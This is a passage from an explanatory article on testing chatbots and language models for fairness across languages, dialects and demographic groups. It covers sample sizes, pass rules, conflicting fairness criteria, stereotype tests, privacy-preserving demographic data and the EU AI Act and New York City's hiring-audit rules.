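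Questions can also come from the logs of a chatbot already in use, but logs cover only current users. Reporting each age group separately does not fully solve this, because the older people who still use the chatbot may be those it serves best. If it is right 85 percent of the time for half of older residents and 35 percent for the rest, and the second half has stopped using it, the logs will give a score of 85 percent for older residents instead of 60. Logs are useful for finding faults in an existing service, but to decide whether the service is good enough for the people it is meant for, the city has to recruit some who do not use it.

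### How many questions each group needs

A score from a limited number of questions is only an estimate. If a group's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions for that group, about 95 percent of such tests will give a score within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the true value. At 80 percent accuracy, the margin is about 8 points with 100 questions and 2.5 points with 1,000.

Comparing two groups takes more questions, because both scores are uncertain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

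n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. For accuracies of 80 and 75 percent, this gives about 1,090. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number.

| Questions per group | Margin at 80% accuracy | Chance of detecting 80% against 75% | Expected lowest score among 20 groups that are all at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 14% | 72.5% |
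| 400 | ±3.9 points | 40% | 76.3% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 76% | 77.6% |
| 4,000 | ±1.2 points | almost 100% | 78.8% |

When many groups are tested, the lowest score tends to fall below that group's true performance because scores are noisy. With 100 questions per group, the best and worst groups would typically score about 15 points apart even if no real gap existed. The remedy is to retest the lowest-scoring group with new questions and use only the second score, which is not affected by bad luck in the first test.

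Matched questions reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose a model answers the same questions in two dialects, and gets 10 percent of them right only in the first dialect and 5 percent right only in the second. Accuracy then differs by 5 points, as before, but about 470 matched questions are enough to detect the difference, because the two versions of each question are otherwise equally hard. None of these figures allow for faulty translations, wrong answer keys or a model that answers differently each time.

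The number of questions becomes unmanageable when groups intersect. If the city wants to compare every combination of six languages, five age bands and two sexes, it would need 1,090 questions for each of 60 groups, or 65,400 in total.

Pooled statistical models, usually called multilevel models, make better use of a small test. They predict each combination's score from the overall effects of language, age and sex, then adjust the prediction towards the score that the combination actually got. The adjusted estimate is

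prediction + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (score − prediction),

where s is the uncertainty of the score and τ is how far combinations typically differ from their predictions. Suppose the prediction for older Somali-speaking women is 80 percent, their score is 60 percent and τ is 5 points. With 25 questions, s is about 8 points and the estimate is 74. With 400 questions, s is about 2 points and the estimate is 63.

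This prevents a few unlucky questions from causing false alarm, but it can also hide a serious failure. If the chatbot's true accuracy for these women is only 60 percent, an estimate of 74 percent from 25 questions is far too high. The city should publish the raw score and the number of questions next to the estimate, and write more questions for any combination whose raw score is very low.

### A rule for passing

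A pass rule chosen after the test is of little use, because with 20 groups and several ways of scoring, somebody can nearly always find a threshold that the preferred model meets.

The rule also has to specify whether uncertain results count for or against the model. If a model fails only when it does significantly worse on one group than on the others, a developer can pass by testing too little, since a test with 100 questions per group misses a five-point gap 86 percent of the time. The opposite rule requires the lower end of each group's 95 percent range to be at least 75 percent. The model then has to score about 78 percent for a group with 1,000 questions and about 83 percent for one with 100, which gives the developer a reason to collect more questions from small groups.

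A strict rule produces false alarms, however. If a model serves 20 groups equally well and each comparison independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 64 percent of tests will produce at least one. The city could decide in advance to run a second test with new questions after a failure, and to reject the model only if it fails again.

The rule should also guard against levelling down. Suppose the current chatbot scores 92 percent in English and 74 percent in Somali, and the city has two possible replacements.

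| Model | English | Somali | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| Replacement A | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Replacement B | 93% | 81% | 12 points |

A rule based on the gap would choose A, although B is better in both languages. The city can rule out A by requiring that no group's score fall by more than, say, 2 points. If B did not exist, the choice would be harder, because A raises the score for Somali speakers by 2 points but lowers it for English speakers by 12. The city might then keep the current model for English and use A for Somali.

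Repeating the test catches losses that appear after a model has passed, for example when the developer quantises it. Asking the old and new versions the same questions makes the comparison more precise. With 1,000 questions, if a tenth of the answers change between right and wrong, the margin of error on the change in a group's score is about 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 points if each version answers different questions. Some questions should stay unused, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model to the same test will eventually fit it to those particular questions.

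### When fairness criteria conflict

The city's chatbot can make one kind of error, a wrong answer. A model that sorts items into two classes can make two kinds, false positives and false negatives, and it may be impossible to equalise every measure that matters across groups. Suppose a model that flags posts for removal is run on 1,000 posts from each of two groups. Half of group A's posts and a fifth of group B's break the rules.

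| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision (share of flagged posts that break the rules) | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate (share of rule-breaking posts not flagged) | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate (share of harmless posts flagged) | 20% | 5% |

The model is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of bad posts, yet a harmless post from group A is four times as likely to be flagged. This is a matter of arithmetic. If b is the base rate, the share of a group's posts that break the rules, then

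false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in work on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. If two groups have different base rates but equal precision and equal miss rates, their false-positive rates must differ unless the model makes no false positives. If the developer instead held the false-positive rate at 5 percent and the miss rate at 20 percent for both groups, precision would be 94 percent for group A and 80 percent for group B, so a flag would be stronger evidence against group A's posts than against group B's.

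*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) cites related results by Kleinberg and colleagues and others, and concludes that fairness measures of different types always conflict unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. That is slightly too broad, since precision and miss rates are both equal across groups in the table. The conflict appears when false-positive rates must also be equal.

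The choice depends on who is harmed by each error. People who write harmless posts care about the false-positive rate, targets of abuse care about the miss rate, and moderators who check the flags care about precision. The same conflict arises when a language model screens job applications or looks for fraud. It also arises in ordinary chatbots that refuse dangerous requests, because they may refuse more harmless requests from speakers of one dialect than from others. It mostly does not arise in translation and question answering, where the model does not sort people or their messages into two classes.

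The base rates may be wrong. In Gupta and colleagues' toxic speech data, annotators had marked 96 percent of the African American English tweets as toxic and 75 percent of the others. Suppose a filter had 98 percent precision and a 10 percent miss rate for both groups. By the formula, it would flag 44 percent of the harmless tweets in African American English and 5.5 percent of the other harmless tweets. If prejudice inflated the 96 percent figure, the filter would flag many more harmless tweets than these figures suggest, and the test would count those flags as correct.

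### Stereotype tests and performance gaps

Many fairness tests do not measure how well a model works for the people who use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, reviewed 16 datasets chosen from 137 candidates and found that most fairness datasets are only in English. Many of them use sentences that differ only in the identity they mention. For example, a model should detect the same sentiment in "I am a Black woman and I love this song" and "I am a white man and I love this song." This tests how a model treats text that mentions a group, but it does not measure performance gaps, which concern text that the group's members write or read.

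Cabello and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that a model's bias against a group can be unrelated to how well the model works for that group. In an imagined country with four regions, people in each region use the name of one other region as an insult. Southerners, for example, use "northern" to mean something bad. A classifier trained on everyone's text learns that "northern" is negative, which is a bias against northerners. Removing that association does not improve the classifier for northerners, who never use the word, and makes it worse for southerners, for whom "northern" makes up a quarter of the words in the example.

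The developer's correction would help northerners only if they used "northern" more than other people do, or used it in a different sense. Cabello and colleagues cite several studies in which members of a group instead talk a lot about people outside it. For instance, names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. The main exception is reclaimed slurs, which members of a group may use among themselves without intending an insult.

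The researchers also compared the two kinds of measurement in 13 models from before chatbots. Three stereotype measures recorded how strongly each model linked "he" or "she" with various jobs. The performance gap was the difference between how often a model's best guess for a missing word matched men's choices and how often it matched women's. RoBERTa-base had one of the stronger stereotypes by one measure, but its performance gap was only 0.14 points.

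The paper gives only the sign of each correlation. The correlation between the size of the stereotype on that measure and the size of the gap, calculated from the paper's published scores, is about −0.04. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the experiment does not establish that the two are unrelated in general. The gaps were also small, at most 1.63 points, which leaves little for a stereotype score to predict. The disagreement between stereotype tests is better evidence against relying on them. For example, the cased version of BERT-large linked the jobs more with women on one measure and more with men on another.

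Cabello and colleagues add that a performance gap can arise without any of the usual kinds of bias. If dyslexic people spell words in more varied ways, a model may serve them worse even when the data represent them fully. No stereotype test would reveal this gap. Stereotypes also matter, for example when a model writes job references, so a developer may need to test for both stereotypes and performance gaps.

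Tests that swap identities also count any change in the answer as an error, but sometimes the answer should change. Doctors recommend more iron for most women of childbearing age than for men, so a model that gave both the same figure would pass the swap test but give one group the wrong figure. Researchers call the ability to make such distinctions "difference awareness". A test of it needs pairs of questions that call for the same answer and pairs that call for different ones, with a separate score for each set. A model that ignores identity would score 100 percent on the first set and 0 on the second, and a single average of 50 percent would not show that all its errors were in the second.

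Some questions do not clearly belong in one set. Most people would accept different medical advice for different bodies, but people disagree about affirmative action, which Cabello and colleagues give as an example of a biased process meant to produce a fairer result. For questions like that, the developer has to state which answer counts as correct and why.

### When nobody knows who the users are

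The city can test languages and dialects with questions written for the purpose, without knowing anything about individual users. Comparing a running service's results by ethnicity, disability or sexuality is harder because it requires this information about users. *Eyes Off My Data*, a report by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, explains why companies often lack it. Privacy law restricts collection, and legal departments usually advise against asking. People who are asked may not answer, or may answer falsely. A company that finds discrimination and has no plan to correct it may also face legal liability.

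Some companies guess a person's group from indirect signs, a method Partnership on AI calls largely inaccurate. Placing people in the wrong group tends to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time for the majority and 70 percent for the minority. If a fifth of the people the company places in the minority belong to the majority, the minority's measured accuracy rises to 74 percent.

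Collecting the data creates risks such as leaks, misclassification and uses people never agreed to. These risks are greatest for marginalised people, who may also have the most to gain from a test. But without the data, discrimination can remain hidden.

Apple tried to reduce the risk of collecting demographic data when it checked whether some groups had more trouble adding identity cards to their iPhones. It asked users to opt in, analysed their data on their own phones, added random noise to protect individuals and limited storage to 90 days. Experts consulted by Partnership on AI supported several of these choices but said that privacy technology alone does not deal with the harms of collecting such data. Apple is a member of Partnership on AI, so the coalition's report on this work is not fully independent.

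The noise also makes small groups harder to measure. In one textbook method, each phone reports truthfully whether the task succeeded with probability 3/4 and reports the opposite otherwise. This satisfies differential privacy with e^ε = 3. If the true success rate is 80 percent, about 65 percent of phones report success, from which the company can estimate the true rate. But with 1,000 people, the noise increases the margin of error from 2.5 to 5.9 percentage points, and restoring the original precision would take nearly six times as many people. People who opt in may also differ from those who refuse. For many evaluations, a paid panel of volunteers who state their own background would be simpler and not require data about every user.

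European law now allows more of this testing. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, to look for bias. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, a 2026 amendment extends this permission to developers and users of other AI systems and models but does not require them to test. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to allow such use only where strictly necessary and to keep its scope narrow, and the final text does require strict necessity.

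Two of the conditions make repeated or independent testing difficult. The developer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended, so it may have to collect the data again after the next change to the model. It must also keep other parties from accessing the data. Read literally, this bars outside evaluators from examining the data, although they could still design a test for the developer to run.

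### What developers publish and what the law requires

Anthropic's published exam scores by language cover some of the six steps. The questions match across languages, and the company gives separate results for each of its four current models. But the scores are broken down only by language, not by dialect, age or disability, and the exam does not test a particular use. The scores also leave out Somali, so they would not help the city decide whether Claude can explain housing benefit in that language.

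The AI Act requires more, although mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the developer's technical file must include what the system is "designed to optimise for", how accurate it is for the specific groups it is meant to serve, and how the developer tested for discriminatory effects. The developer must also explain why its performance measures are suitable and describe relevant changes over the system's life. A developer that trained for the best average and reported only an average would therefore have to justify both choices.

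*Article 10*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires test data to suit the groups for whom the system is intended, which supports testing on intended users rather than current ones. It also requires developers to look for possible biases in their data and take measures against them.

Buyers may learn less than the authorities, because the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to report its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". None of these provisions sets a minimum score, a maximum acceptable gap or a number of test questions. A developer could comply with the wording by using 100 questions per group, which would usually be too few to detect a five-point gap.

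Technical standards may eventually specify these details. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development.

These delays helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the original schedule, all the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by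 2 August 2030.

A chatbot that only explains benefit rules would probably not count as high-risk, while a system that decides claims would. The duties for the general-purpose language model behind either system have applied since August 2025 but require much less. The developer has to document its training data, including "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable" (text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). This duty concerns the data and does not require the developer to report how well the model works for each group.

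New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. Employers who use such a tool need a recent independent audit that compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. This covers intersecting groups and repeated testing better than the AI Act does. But the comparison does not measure whether the tool judged anyone correctly, and the city's rules set no pass mark. The rules also let the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Among 10,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 199 people, which is easily enough to detect that a tool selects 15 percent of them and 30 percent of everyone else.
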